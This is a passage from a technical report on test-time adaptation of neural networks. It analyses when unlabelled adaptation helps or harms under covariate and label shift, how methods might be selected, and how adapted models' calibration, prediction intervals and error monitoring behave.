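Adaptation helped in all three conditions and beat fine-tuning at night. The gains look much smaller on another measure, the RMSE of the logarithm of distance. At night, adaptation reduced this error only from 0.624 to 0.573, while fine-tuning reduced it to 0.295. The logarithmic measure penalises severe underestimates more heavily than relative error does. For a point 20 metres away, estimates of 1 and 39 metres both have a relative error of 0.95, but their logarithmic errors are 3.0 and 0.67. Adaptation may therefore have left many points looking much too close, which matters for a car.

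Accuracy improved up to about 16 training steps per frame and then fell, which Upadhyay attributes to overfitting. Keeping the changes permanently would be risky, since the network fine-tuned on night videos had an error of 0.462 on KITTI, versus 0.115 for the source network.

To save time, Upadhyay trained only on selected frames and used the adapted network until the next selected frame. When each round of training restarted from the source parameters, selecting more frames kept improving accuracy. When each round instead continued from the previous one, accuracy improved at first but fell as the rounds became more frequent. The main comparison covers only large shifts, so it doesn't test whether adaptation would harm the network on ordinary daytime video.

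### What separates the gains from the losses

On mild corruptions, the CIFAR-10-C classifier lost about a point from adaptation because there was little to correct. Tent's much larger losses, 63 points on fog and 61 on EEG, came from collapse and meaningless BN statistics, respectively. Adaptation could have helped in both cases. On fog, ETA raised the same transformer's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.3%. A high score from the frozen model therefore indicates a risk of small losses but not of large ones.

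A low score from the frozen model doesn't mean adaptation can improve it much. The QQQ classifier was right only 50.3% of the time, but daily price movements may be almost unpredictable for any model. A more useful measure of headroom is the gap in score between the frozen model and the same network fine-tuned with labels. On UTKFace, SSA closed 97% of that gap on Gaussian noise, 60% on elastic warping and 46% on brightness. Corruption benchmarks can't fully separate headroom from the size of the shift, because raising the severity usually increases both.

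The type of shift also matters. Noise and blur change the level and spread of many features at once, which refreshed statistics and affine updates can partly correct. When the seasonal pattern of a time series switches, the same recent values lead to different future ones, and rescaling features cannot supply a pattern that was absent from the training data. Changes in financial markets may be of this kind too, which would help explain why affine updates did so badly on QQQ.

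Batch size limits which methods a developer can use. Jang and colleagues kept the statistics fixed, so they could adapt to one segment at a time. SSA needs a batch. A memory of 16 recent inputs like theirs could supply one, but sampling noise alone would then add about 0.15 per direction to the loss.

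## Can unlabelled data show whether adapting will help?

The age network's average prediction can rise because a camera makes skin look rougher or because the population is older. An alignment loss pulls the average back down in both cases, which corrects the error caused by the camera but makes correct predictions for older people too low.

### A break-even rule for regression

As an illustration, suppose the frozen model predicts every age $d$ years too high, and the true average age has risen by $D$ years since training. *Recentring* subtracts a constant from every prediction so that the average prediction returns to its source value $m$.

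Over a batch of $n$ photographs, the average prediction is $m+D+d+e$, where $e$ is the chance error from using a small sample. If the predictions have standard deviation $s$, then $e^2$ averages $s^2/n$. Recentring subtracts $D+d+e$, so a new photograph of a person aged $y$ gets the prediction

$$(y+d)-(D+d+e)=y-D-e .$$

The bias $d$ has gone, but the real change in the population has become an error of $-D$. The added squared error is therefore $d^2$ for the frozen model and $D^2+s^2/n$ for the recentred one. Random errors in individual predictions add the same amount to both and drop out. Recentring wins only if

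$$d^2>D^2+\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The table works through two cases with $s=20$ and $n=64$, so that $s^2/n$ is 6.25. The last row applies only half of the correction.

| | Mostly the camera | Mostly the population |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the frozen model, $d$ | 8 | 2 |
| Rise in the true average age, $D$ | 2 | 8 |
| Rise in the average prediction | 10 | 10 |
| Added squared error, frozen | 64 | 4 |
| Added squared error, recentred | 10.25 | 70.25 |
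| Added squared error, recentred halfway | 10.56 | 10.56 |

Unlabelled data give only the sum $D+d$, the rise in the average prediction, which is 10 years in both cases. Recentring cuts the error sharply in the camera case but multiplies it by almost 18 in the population case. If $S$ is the observed rise, recentring helps only when $D<S/2-s^2/(2nS)$. With a rise of 10 years and 64 photographs, less than 4.7 years of the rise must be real for recentring to help.

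The halfway correction is nearly as good as full recentring when the camera caused the shift, and much less harmful when the population has changed. Anchoring the parameters to their source values has a similar effect.

Small batches can make recentring harmful even when the population hasn't changed. With $D=0$ and a bias of two years, recentring needs more than $400/4=100$ photographs to beat the frozen model. For correlated video frames with a dependence factor of 5 in the formula from Zhou and colleagues, that threshold could rise to 500.

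The rule helps explain the results that Adachi and colleagues obtained with SSA and other methods. Their face experiment corrupted the photographs but kept the same people, so $D$ was zero by design and conditions were the most favourable for alignment. Their housing experiment moved from inland to coastal areas, where homes usually cost more, so the average price probably changed too. Refreshing the BN statistics did harm, but SSA still helped slightly, so a change in the answers doesn't always prevent alignment from helping. Adachi and colleagues warn that a model may adapt to biased target data, and they advise careful monitoring.

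### Why alignment fails when the answers change

The $D^2$ term isn't special to recentring. Suppose adaptation succeeded completely, so that the predictions had the same distribution on target data as on source data. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The standard deviation of the errors is at least the difference between the standard deviations of the predictions and the true ages. So if the source ages have a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 20, and the model moves to a school where they are 12 and 4, the mean squared error is at least

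$$(35-12)^2+(20-4)^2=785 ,$$

an RMSE of 28 years. The frozen model might have made no errors at all in that school.

Classification has similar limits. If half of the source examples are positive but only an eighth of the target examples are, a classifier with perfectly aligned features still labels half of the target examples positive, so at least three eighths of its answers are wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general bound of this kind. When the label distributions differ enough, aligning the features more closely while keeping the source error low increases the target error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows that with perfectly aligned features and no source error, the target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two label distributions, a measure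 of how much they differ. Affine updates over a few batches rarely align features perfectly, so the harm in practice is usually smaller.

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, show how the harm arises. In their example, two equally common classes have inputs centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier that separates them at zero has an error of 2.3%. When the class at −2 grows to seven eighths of the data, the overall mean moves to −1.5. Shifting the data to bring that mean back to zero moves the common class from −2 to −0.5 and raises the error to 27%.

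Burns and Steinhardt found the same effect in a BN classifier on CIFAR-10-C. Updating the BN statistics raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6% when all ten categories were present, but accuracy fell below 50% when the images came from one category. Keeping the source statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 BN layers prevented most of the loss, while keeping them in the first layers did not. Their explanation is that early layers respond to edges and colours, which most categories share, while late layers respond to the categories themselves.

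The failure also occurs on uncorrupted data. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, gave a BN classifier clean CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of a single category. The frozen model classified 95.0% of them correctly, and refreshing the statistics cut this by 75 points. In the last layers, each category forms a tight cluster, so subtracting the batch mean removes what identifies the category. The damage was greatest for the category that filled the batch, while absent categories were hardly affected.

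Their remedy is to adapt only some channels. Before deployment, the developer measures how far each channel's statistics move when only one category is present, which requires labelled source data. The method then keeps the source statistics for the most sensitive channels, and for a growing share of channels in later layers. On single-category batches, this limited the loss to 8 points on clean images and gained 3.8 points over the frozen model under the most severe corruption.

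These results matter for SSA because its loss uses the network's final features, where label shift is most harmful. The loss also gives extra weight to the directions that change the prediction most, and an older population would shift the features along those directions. The same risk applies to an LN network through its gradient steps.

Alignment can also go wrong when the answers haven't changed, so knowing that the population is stable isn't enough to make adaptation safe. Burns and Steinhardt covered the edges of clean photographs with a black border that left a quarter of the area visible. The border changed each channel's mean and variance, so updating the normalisation statistics rescaled the visible part wrongly, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 52.5%.

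### When the evidence cannot determine the best choice

A *selector* is a rule that uses unlabelled data to decide whether to adapt, and with which method. In *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) examine what any selector could achieve. The selector chooses between *actions*, which are keeping the frozen model or applying one of a fixed list of adaptation methods. A *world* is a possible target distribution over inputs and correct answers, together with the way the data arrive. The selector receives only some summary of the inputs, such as the model's average confidence.

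The best action is *identifiable* from a summary if at least one action is best in every world that would produce the same distribution of summaries. If the frozen model is best in all of these worlds, keeping it is right even though the true world and the model's error remain unknown.

Suppose instead that two equally likely worlds produce the same summaries but have different best actions. A selector that sees only the summaries chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its probabilities of being right in the two worlds therefore sum to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on average. If every wrong choice raises the loss by at least $\Delta$ over the best action, the average increase is at least $\Delta/2$.

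In the two age cases above, a wrong choice between freezing and recentring adds at least 53.75 to the squared error. A selector that uses only the average prediction therefore adds at least 26.9 on average. Including the halfway correction in the list of actions cuts the average added error to about 3.4. The theorem limits how well a selector can choose from a given list, but a better list can reduce the error that a wrong choice adds.

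More unlabelled data can show whether adapting will help only if the inputs differ between cases where it helps and cases where it hurts. Jhawar and Wang construct two cases that cannot be distinguished with any amount of unlabelled data, because both have the same three kinds of input in the same proportions and differ only in how the answer depends on the input. Adapting cuts the error from 56% to 25% in one case and raises it from 21% to 53% in the other.

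If the summaries differ somewhat between the worlds, the selector's minimum error falls to $(1-\text{TV})/2$. Here TV is the total variation distance between the summaries' distributions in the two worlds, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap. With a TV of 0.6, the selector is still wrong at least 20% of the time.

Jhawar and Wang also study a simple classifier that resembles the regression illustration. Two equally common classes have inputs centred at $-\mu$ and $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the frozen classifier separates them at zero. A shift moves all the inputs by $\delta$. Recentring moves the boundary to the average of $n$ unlabelled inputs. They prove that the frozen model is better below one critical shift and recentring is better above it. For large $n$, the critical shift is about

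$$\delta_c\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the threshold is 0.56 for 16 inputs and 0.14 for 256. Its numerator is the standard deviation of all the inputs together, so the classifier's rule is the same as the regression rule $d^2>s^2/n$ with no change in the population. The two rules agree because the classifier's error, like squared error, grows roughly with the square of a small displacement.

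For the same classifier, a rise in the average input from 0 to 1 can require opposite corrections, depending on its cause. If every input has moved up by 1, the frozen model's error is 8.0% and recentring restores it to 2.3%. The average also rises to 1 if the classes stay where they were but the upper class grows from half to three quarters of the data. The frozen model's error is then 2.3%, and recentring raises it to 11.9%. The boundary should move slightly down, to −0.27, because the upper class is now more common, but recentring moves it up.

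A selector that used more than the mean could tell these two cases apart. The variance of the inputs is 5 when everything has moved and 4 when the proportions have changed. In the age example, a camera that adds eight years to every prediction leaves their spread unchanged, while testing on people in a retirement home narrows it. The spread wouldn't distinguish the camera's effect from a new population in which everyone was older by the same amount.

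### Choosing after trying the candidates

One way to choose is to run several versions of the adaptation and compare them using a score that needs no labels. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) tested this on seven methods and five image datasets, using classifiers with batch normalisation and batches of ten images. For each method, they tried several settings, such as learning rates, and compared different ways of selecting one. The table shows the resulting accuracy (%) for two entropy-based methods.

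| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent, CIFAR-100-C | Tent, ImageNet-C | EATA, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.6 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Agreement between altered copies | 59.6 | 29.8 | 23.4 |
| Accuracy on source data | 59.9 | 28.0 | 28.9 |
| Accuracy on another benchmark | 59.6 | 31.1 | 14.6 |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled target images | 59.2 | 30.3 | 32.3 |
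| Accuracy on all target images | 60.2 | 31.4 | 36.0 |

Choosing the version with the lowest entropy worked very badly because these methods already minimise entropy, so the chosen version had usually collapsed. The equivalent for SSA would be to choose the version with the lowest alignment loss. That loss penalises collapse, but in a retirement home the version with the lowest loss would be the one that had moved the predictions furthest towards the wrong average.

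No label-free score was consistently good. Agreement between copies worked fairly well for the entropy-based methods, but good and bad settings often differed only slightly in score. Choosing settings was harder on longer streams. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, Tent reached 60.4% with the best settings but 28.7% with settings chosen on another benchmark. MEMO, which resets after every image, was the only method that did well however the settings were chosen.

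Adapting can do worse than leaving the model frozen, even with well-chosen settings. On DomainNet-126, where the shift is between styles such as photographs and sketches, six of the seven methods scored below the frozen model when their settings were chosen using all the true labels. Tent scored 52.2% and the frozen model 54.7%. A selector therefore needs to include the frozen model among its options.

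Running the candidate models can reveal information that a summary of the inputs leaves out. But the theorem still applies when all the inputs look the same in both worlds, because the adapted models are computed from the source model and those unlabelled inputs, so their predictions would look the same too.

### Choosing before adapting

Running every candidate method takes a lot of computation, so Danilowski, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *MORPHEUS*, try to predict the best one in advance. Their selector runs the frozen classifier once on the target data and records either the average entropy of the predictions or five measures of how tightly the features cluster around the predicted categories. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, uses these numbers to estimate each method's accuracy. They train it on kinds of corruption for which they have labels and test it on others.

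The main test used a vision transformer with LN on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions. The frozen model averaged 54.7% accuracy. SPA, the best of the nine methods, averaged 65.2%, and the selector based on entropy averaged 65.1%. The selector couldn't have gained much over SPA, because choosing the best method for every corruption would have averaged only about 65.7%. It was more useful on low contrast, where it scored 60.3% against 57.6% for SPA, and where some methods sometimes failed completely.

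The clustering measures predicted each method's accuracy better than entropy did, with a typical error of 5.4 points instead of 8.6, but using them to choose a method gave a lower average accuracy, 64.1%. A selector needs to rank the best few methods correctly, and a smaller average error doesn't guarantee that. The approach also assumes that the developer has labelled examples of several shifts similar to those that will occur in deployment. Entropy and the clustering measures both depend on predicted categories, so a regression model would need replacements for them.

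### The same images in a different order

Danilowski and colleagues found that the method DeYO could collapse or succeed on the same low-contrast images depending on the order of the batches, so a summary of the data that ignores order can't predict which will happen. Jhawar and Wang tested how often order matters by showing a classifier the same images twice, once shuffled and once in a correlated order, and finding the best of five options each time. The options were the frozen model, refreshed normalisation statistics, Tent, DeYO and another adaptation method, ROID.

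The best option changed in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126. Within each pair, the images and the frozen model's predictions for them were identical. The researchers then trained selectors on different kinds of evidence. The table shows the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with always making the best choice.

| Evidence | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 |
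|---|---|---|
| None (always keep the frozen model) | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| Average entropy (MORPHEUS) | 4.14 | 4.89 |
| Detailed summary that ignores order | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Summary that includes changes over time | 0.31 | 0.03 |

On DomainNet-126, 11 numbers were enough to reach the 0.03. They describe how the frozen model's confidence and predicted categories vary from one group of 32 images to the next. A linear model using the same 11 numbers lost only 0.06 points.

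The DomainNet-126 test was easy in one respect, because the frozen model was the best option in all 36 correlated worlds. A selector only had to detect the correlation and leave the model alone. The advantage of using order also depended on the kind of stream. Order helps a selector when it affects which option is best, but can mislead it otherwise. On CIFAR streams generated at random instead of in matched pairs, the selector that used order lost 0.34 points, compared with 0.21 for the better version of MORPHEUS that uses clustering.

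All these tests used classifiers, and Jhawar and Wang's used mainly one family of models. The theorem about indistinguishable worlds applies to any prediction task, including regression, but the number of reversals may differ for other tasks and models.

### Information that would settle the choice

The most direct solution is to label a few target examples. In Cygert and colleagues' tests, choosing settings with 100 labelled target images usually gave results within a point of those from choosing with all the labels. A regression model with a constant bias could need fewer. Suppose its individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 years around that bias. Subtracting the average error on 16 labelled photographs leaves an added squared error of $64/16=4$, however the population has changed. In the camera case above, the added squared error is 64 for the frozen model and 10.25 for recentring.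 In the population case, it is also 4 for the frozen model. The labelled photographs must be a random sample of the target data, since labels for one year group would show little about the others.

Knowing the average answer can also help, even without individual labels. If the retirement home's records give the average age of its residents, the model can recentre on that average instead of the source average. The $D^2$ term then disappears, leaving an added squared error of 6.25 with 64 photographs. In both cases this is much better than recentring on the source average, although the frozen model is still slightly better in the population case.

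Estimating the new average from a regression model's own predictions fails if the model has a constant bias. The average prediction then gives $D+d$, so a camera that adds eight years to every face would look like an older population. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach for classifiers. It keeps a running average of the predicted category probabilities and uses it to adjust the last part of the network, with a component trained on labelled source data. Under severe label shift, this method did well while most others did worse than the frozen model.

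The operator may know why the data have changed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes changes in how people take images (*acquisition shift*) from changes in how common a condition is (*prevalence shift*), so that researchers can judge which corrections apply. A new camera in the same clinic suggests recentring, and a new clinic with the same camera suggests keeping the frozen model. If the camera changes, the operator could also photograph the same people with the old and new cameras. Their ages are the same in both sets, so the average difference between the predictions measures the bias the new camera adds, without any labels.

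Software can sometimes infer the cause from the data. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a procedure for classifiers:

1. Test whether the target data differ from the reference data.
2. If they do, estimate how common each category is in the target data, and adjust for the difference.
3. Test again. If the difference has disappeared, attribute it to prevalence.
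4. If a difference remains, there is covariate shift. If the adjustment removed the difference in the model's outputs, prevalence has changed as well.

For age estimation, this would mean reweighting the source photographs to match the ages in the target data. Old faces from a retirement home should then resemble the old faces in the source data, while noisy photographs would still look different. The procedure would be least reliable for camera faults whose effects closely resemble ageing, which are also the faults most likely to make adaptation with an alignment loss go wrong.

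The order of the data can show when alignment is risky. With $s=20$ and batches of 64 unrelated people, the average prediction should vary between batches with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. If the standard deviation is 10 years, the stream is probably sorted, and a model that updates batch by batch is likely to drift. Order may also suggest the cause of a lasting change. If the average prediction rises suddenly on the day someone replaces the camera, the new camera is the likely cause, unless the clinic moved to a new neighbourhood on the same day.

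## Can the uncertainty of an adapted model be trusted?

Adaptation can lower a model's average error and still leave its users misinformed about how far off individual predictions may be. A clinic that receives an age estimate of 47 also needs to know whether the true age probably lies between 44 and 50 or between 30 and 64. Uncertainty estimates are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the true values fall within the predicted ranges.

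A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 45 are correct, and 40 with 60% confidence, of which 24 are correct. The gaps are 15 and 0 points, so the calibration error is 9 points.

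A regression model is calibrated if its 90% prediction intervals contain the correct value 90% of the time. The intervals must also be narrow enough to be useful, since an interval from 0 to 120 years would contain almost any person's age.

### Why entropy minimisation makes classifiers overconfident

A two-category classifier gives the first category a probability $p$, with log-odds $a$. The slope of the entropy with respect to $a$ is $-a\,p(1-p)$, so a step that lowers the entropy always moves $a$ further from zero. If $a$ goes from 1 to 2, the confidence rises from 73% to 88%, but the predicted category stays the same. If the classifier was right on 73% of such inputs, it is now 15 points overconfident.

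In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) found that entropy-based methods tended to increase the calibration error of a vision transformer with layer normalisation on clean ImageNet photographs, where there was nothing to correct. Its accuracy remained almost unchanged.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* measures the effect on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions. The table gives accuracy and calibration error in per cent, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

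| Method | LN transformer, accuracy | LN transformer, calibration error | BN ResNet-50, accuracy | BN ResNet-50, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 39.8 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| Refreshed BN statistics | – | – | 33.7 | 2.7 |
| Tent | 53.9 | 8.8 | 43.1 | 8.5 |
| CoTTA | 50.5 | 27.6 | 38.8 | 29.3 |
| EATA | 62.6 | 14.6 | 48.4 | 14.3 |
| EATA-C | 66.7 | 5.1 | 49.5 | 5.7 |

EATA was nearly nine points more accurate than Tent on the LN network, but its calibration error was much larger. The comparison favours Tent, because its parameters were reset to their source values before each corruption, while the other methods in the lower rows ran through all 15 without a reset. The averages also obscure bad cases such as Gaussian noise, where Tent raised the LN network's accuracy from 12.9% to 33.4% and its calibration error from 14.2% to 24.1%.

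EATA-C, the last method in the table, still updates only affine parameters but replaces the entropy loss. It runs each image through the full network and a smaller one that skips some layers at random, then trains the smaller network to agree with the full one. Where the two predict different categories, a second term lowers the confidence instead of raising it. Most of the improvement came from the agreement term, which alone gave the LN network 65.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 3.3% in a test with a reset before each corruption. However, the frozen network was better calibrated than EATA-C on some mild shifts, such as brightness (2.1% against 3.3%).

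A fixed correction learned before deployment doesn't solve the problem, because calibration changes as the model adapts. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that Tent's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise tripled between the start and the end of adaptation. Its method instead recomputes the confidence for each image. It makes 20 copies of the image's early features and, in each copy, randomly changes every channel's mean and standard deviation, which mostly carry style such as colour and contrast. The confidence is the share of copies that keep the original prediction.

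If confidence were only the share of style copies that agree, a collapsed classifier would get full confidence, since it predicts the same category for everything. The method therefore also distorts the content of the features and multiplies that share by the share of predictions that change. If 18 of 20 style copies agree and 16 of 20 predictions change when the content is distorted, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A fully collapsed classifier gets 0, because none of its predictions change.

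The method had the lowest calibration error in 63 of 72 comparisons. It did less well on the network most relevant to this report, a vision transformer whose LN parameters Tent adapted on ImageNet-C, where its calibration error was 15.5%, compared with 19.8% for a fixed correction learned on source data.

### Prediction intervals after a shift

Regression models usually get their intervals from past errors. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) describes *split conformal prediction* as one of the most common methods of its kind. The developer sets aside labelled source examples, computes the model's absolute error on each, and takes a high quantile $q$ of these errors. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. Every later prediction gets the interval $\hat y\pm q$, which contains the true value at least 90% of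 the time on average.

This guarantee holds for any model and any shape of errors, provided that the new example is *exchangeable* with the set-aside ones, which in practice means that it comes from the same distribution. All the errors must also come from the same model.

Suppose an age model's errors on source photographs are Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5 years, so $q$ is 8.2 years. A new camera then adds 8 years to every prediction and hides some detail, which raises the standard deviation to 8 years. Adaptation removes the bias but can't restore the detail. Later the old camera returns, but the adapted model still subtracts 8 years.

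| Situation | Mean error | Standard deviation | RMSE | Intervals that contain the true age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera, frozen model | 0 | 5 | 5.0 | 90% |
| New camera, frozen model | +8 | 8 | 11.3 | 49% |
| New camera, adapted model | 0 | 8 | 8.0 | 70% |
| Old camera again, adapted model | −8 | 5 | 9.4 | 52% |

The adapted model is more accurate on the new camera's photographs, but its intervals miss the true value three times as often as they should. In the last row, the photographs are exactly like the source data and only the parameters have changed.

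Intervals can also fail with a frozen model and ordinary photographs. If half of the source population is young, with errors that have a standard deviation of 3 years, and half is old, with a standard deviation of 7 years, an interval of ±9 years covers 90% overall. It covers 99.7% of the young but only 80% of the old, so coverage in a retirement home would be 80%.

A developer who keeps the labelled examples can fix part of this problem. Recomputing their errors with the adapted model after each update would catch the problem in the last row of the table but not the one in the third, because these examples are still clean photographs. For covariate shift, Correia and Louizos cite a result that restores coverage by weighting each stored example by how much more common its input is in the target data than in the source data. In the retirement home, the young examples would lose their weight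 and $q$ would rise to about 11.5 years. Weighting can't correct for noise, because all the stored photographs are clean.

### Conformal methods that use unlabelled target data

Several methods use unlabelled target data to adjust conformal predictions, mostly for classifiers, where the prediction is a set of categories instead of an interval. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) resets the threshold for including a category, and reports that this narrows or closes the coverage gap on a variety of natural shifts. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the size of the sets according to the classifier's uncertainty on the target data, and performs nearly as well as methods that use labels.

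Correia and Louizos go further and bound the loss of coverage. Without the true label, a classifier's error score is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores over all the categories. These two extremes give an upper limit on the loss of coverage, and the method reweights the stored examples to reduce that limit. In regression the extremes are much less informative. If ages run from 0 to 100 and the model predicts 47, the absolute error could be anything from 0 to 53 years. They also include a toy regression task, but they keep the model fixed, as in their image experiments.

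For regression, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) describes intervals whose width varies with the input. It divides each stored error by an estimate of uncertainty,

$$\frac{|y-\hat y|}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{data}}^2+\sigma_{\text{model}}^2+\epsilon}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{data}}^2$ covers randomness in the data and $\sigma_{\text{model}}^2$ covers what the model hasn't learned. If the 90% quantile of this ratio is 1.6, an input with a total uncertainty of 3 years gets ±4.8 years and one with 10 years gets ±16. The intervals widen under a shift only if the estimated uncertainty rises with the error, and the guarantee still depends on exchangeability.

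### Uncertainty that the network predicts itself

A regression network can also output a variance for its prediction, as in the Gaussian loss that Upadhyay describes. Affine updates change this variance along with the prediction, because both come from the same normalised features. If minimising the entropy of that Gaussian halves the predicted standard deviation but leaves the errors as they were, a 90% interval that was accurate before adaptation will cover only 59% of the true values.

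Upadhyay avoids this by using the variance only to choose which video frames to train on. The method trains on frames whose entropy is above a threshold, which is a quantile of the reconstruction branch's entropies on source validation frames. These variances describe pixel values, so they can be used to identify an unusual frame but don't give an error bar for the distance to the car ahead.

### Treating the parameters as uncertain

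Instead of keeping one value for each adapted parameter, Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, keep a probability distribution over the values. Each batch takes three steps:

1. Widen the distribution a little, since the conditions may have changed, and optionally pull its mean towards the source parameters.
2. Multiply it by $\exp(-\kappa L)$, where $L$ is the proxy loss and $\kappa$ sets how much to trust it. Parameter values with a low proxy loss become more probable.
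3. Average the predictions over the distribution.

With a Gaussian distribution of mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ after the first step, and a proxy loss with gradient $g$ and curvature $H$ there, the second step is approximately

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1}=\Sigma^{-1}+\kappa H,\qquad m_{\text{new}}=m-\kappa\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}\,g .$$

The curvature of the proxy loss reduces the uncertainty, whether or not minimising that loss makes the predictions more accurate. In the one-parameter illustration of drift, the proxy loss is half the square of the average prediction, so $H=1$. Suppose the shift starts with mean 0 and variance 1, $\kappa=1$, and the distribution is not widened between batches. After ten batches with a mean input of 2, the estimated shift is −1.82 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If a camera caused the rise, the correct shift is −2 and the estimate is good. If the higher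 values were real, the correct shift is 0, which is six standard deviations away. Widening the distribution at each batch would make the estimate less certain, but in the second case it would still be centred in the wrong place.

Corrales and Ríos Insua demonstrate the full method on two-dimensional toy problems with two or three classes. Their neural-network test adapts BN parameters on CIFAR-10-C and reaches 82% accuracy, against 80% for Tent and EATA, but it uses a single value for each parameter, so it doesn't test the uncertainty estimates. The full method would also be hard to scale, because a full covariance matrix for the 38,400 LN parameters of ViT-B/16 would have about 1.5 billion entries. A practical version would have to ignore most of the correlations or compress them.

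### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

A model's operator may need a warning that the whole model has gone wrong more than an error bar on each prediction. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates a classifier's accuracy after adaptation without labels or source data. It runs each image through the network ten more times, switching off random parts of the network each time (*dropout*), and counts how often the predicted category changes. The rate of disagreement equals the error rate, assuming that the altered networks behave like independently trained ones and that their agreement is calibrated.

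A collapsed classifier violates the second assumption because its altered versions all predict the same wrong category. The method therefore multiplies the disagreement by $(E_{\text{avg}}/E_{\text{max}})^{-3}$, where $E_{\text{avg}}$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and $E_{\text{max}}$ is its largest possible value. If predictions concentrate in a few categories and the entropy falls to half its maximum, the factor is 8, and a 5% disagreement becomes an estimated error of 40%.

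The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy of each batch, in percentage points, averaged over six adaptation methods. The network was a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation. The comparison method uses the network's average confidence as its estimate of accuracy.

| Benchmark | One corruption at a time: AETTA | Average confidence | 15 in turn, no reset: AETTA | Average confidence |
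|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 8.6 | 25.4 | 5.7 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 9.6 | 21.7 | 9.2 | 19.7 |

An error of five to ten points is small enough to reveal a collapse but too large to show whether adaptation has gained or lost two points. The estimates were much worse for some methods, with an average error of 20 points for EATA on single CIFAR-100-C corruptions. The correction for crowded predictions doesn't distinguish collapse from a stream that contains few categories, so a healthy model may get a low score on images sorted by category.

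### Alarms with a limit on false alarms

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds the error on source data plus a tolerance. The bound is a *confidence sequence*: it holds at all times at once with a chosen probability, so an operator can check it after every batch without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

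To avoid needing target labels, the monitor flags every prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold. The share of target predictions it flags, minus the share of source predictions that were flagged but correct, gives a lower bound on the target error rate. For example, if it flags 40% of target predictions, and 8% of source predictions were flagged but correct, at least about 32% of target predictions are wrong.

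The bound assumes that false flags are no more common on target data than on source data, apart from an allowance for the errors that the flags miss. Schirmer and colleagues choose a new threshold after each update by running the adapted model on labelled source data, which many deployments won't have. They report that the monitor detected failures reliably and raised no false alarms across a range of methods and shifts.

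The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. A model that becomes confidently wrong on target images while staying accurate on source images produces few flags, so the monitor can fail to raise an alarm. Averaging the error since deployment also delays the alarm. If a model has a 10% error over 1,000 batches and then suddenly gets everything wrong, the average takes 59 more batches to exceed 15%, even if the operator knows every true error.

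### Betting that the data have changed

Bar and colleagues use a statistical test both to detect a shift and to decide how strongly to adapt. For each image they find the percentile $u$ of its entropy among source images, written as a number from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range and averages 0.5. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against that hypothesis:

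$$S_j=S_{j-1}\,\big(1+\varepsilon_j(u_j-0.5)\big).$$

The stake $\varepsilon_j$ depends only on earlier images. With a stake of 1, a percentile of 0.9 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a percentile of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If there is no shift, the game is fair, and the money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If every percentile were 0.7 and the stake stayed at 1, the money would reach 100 after 26 images.

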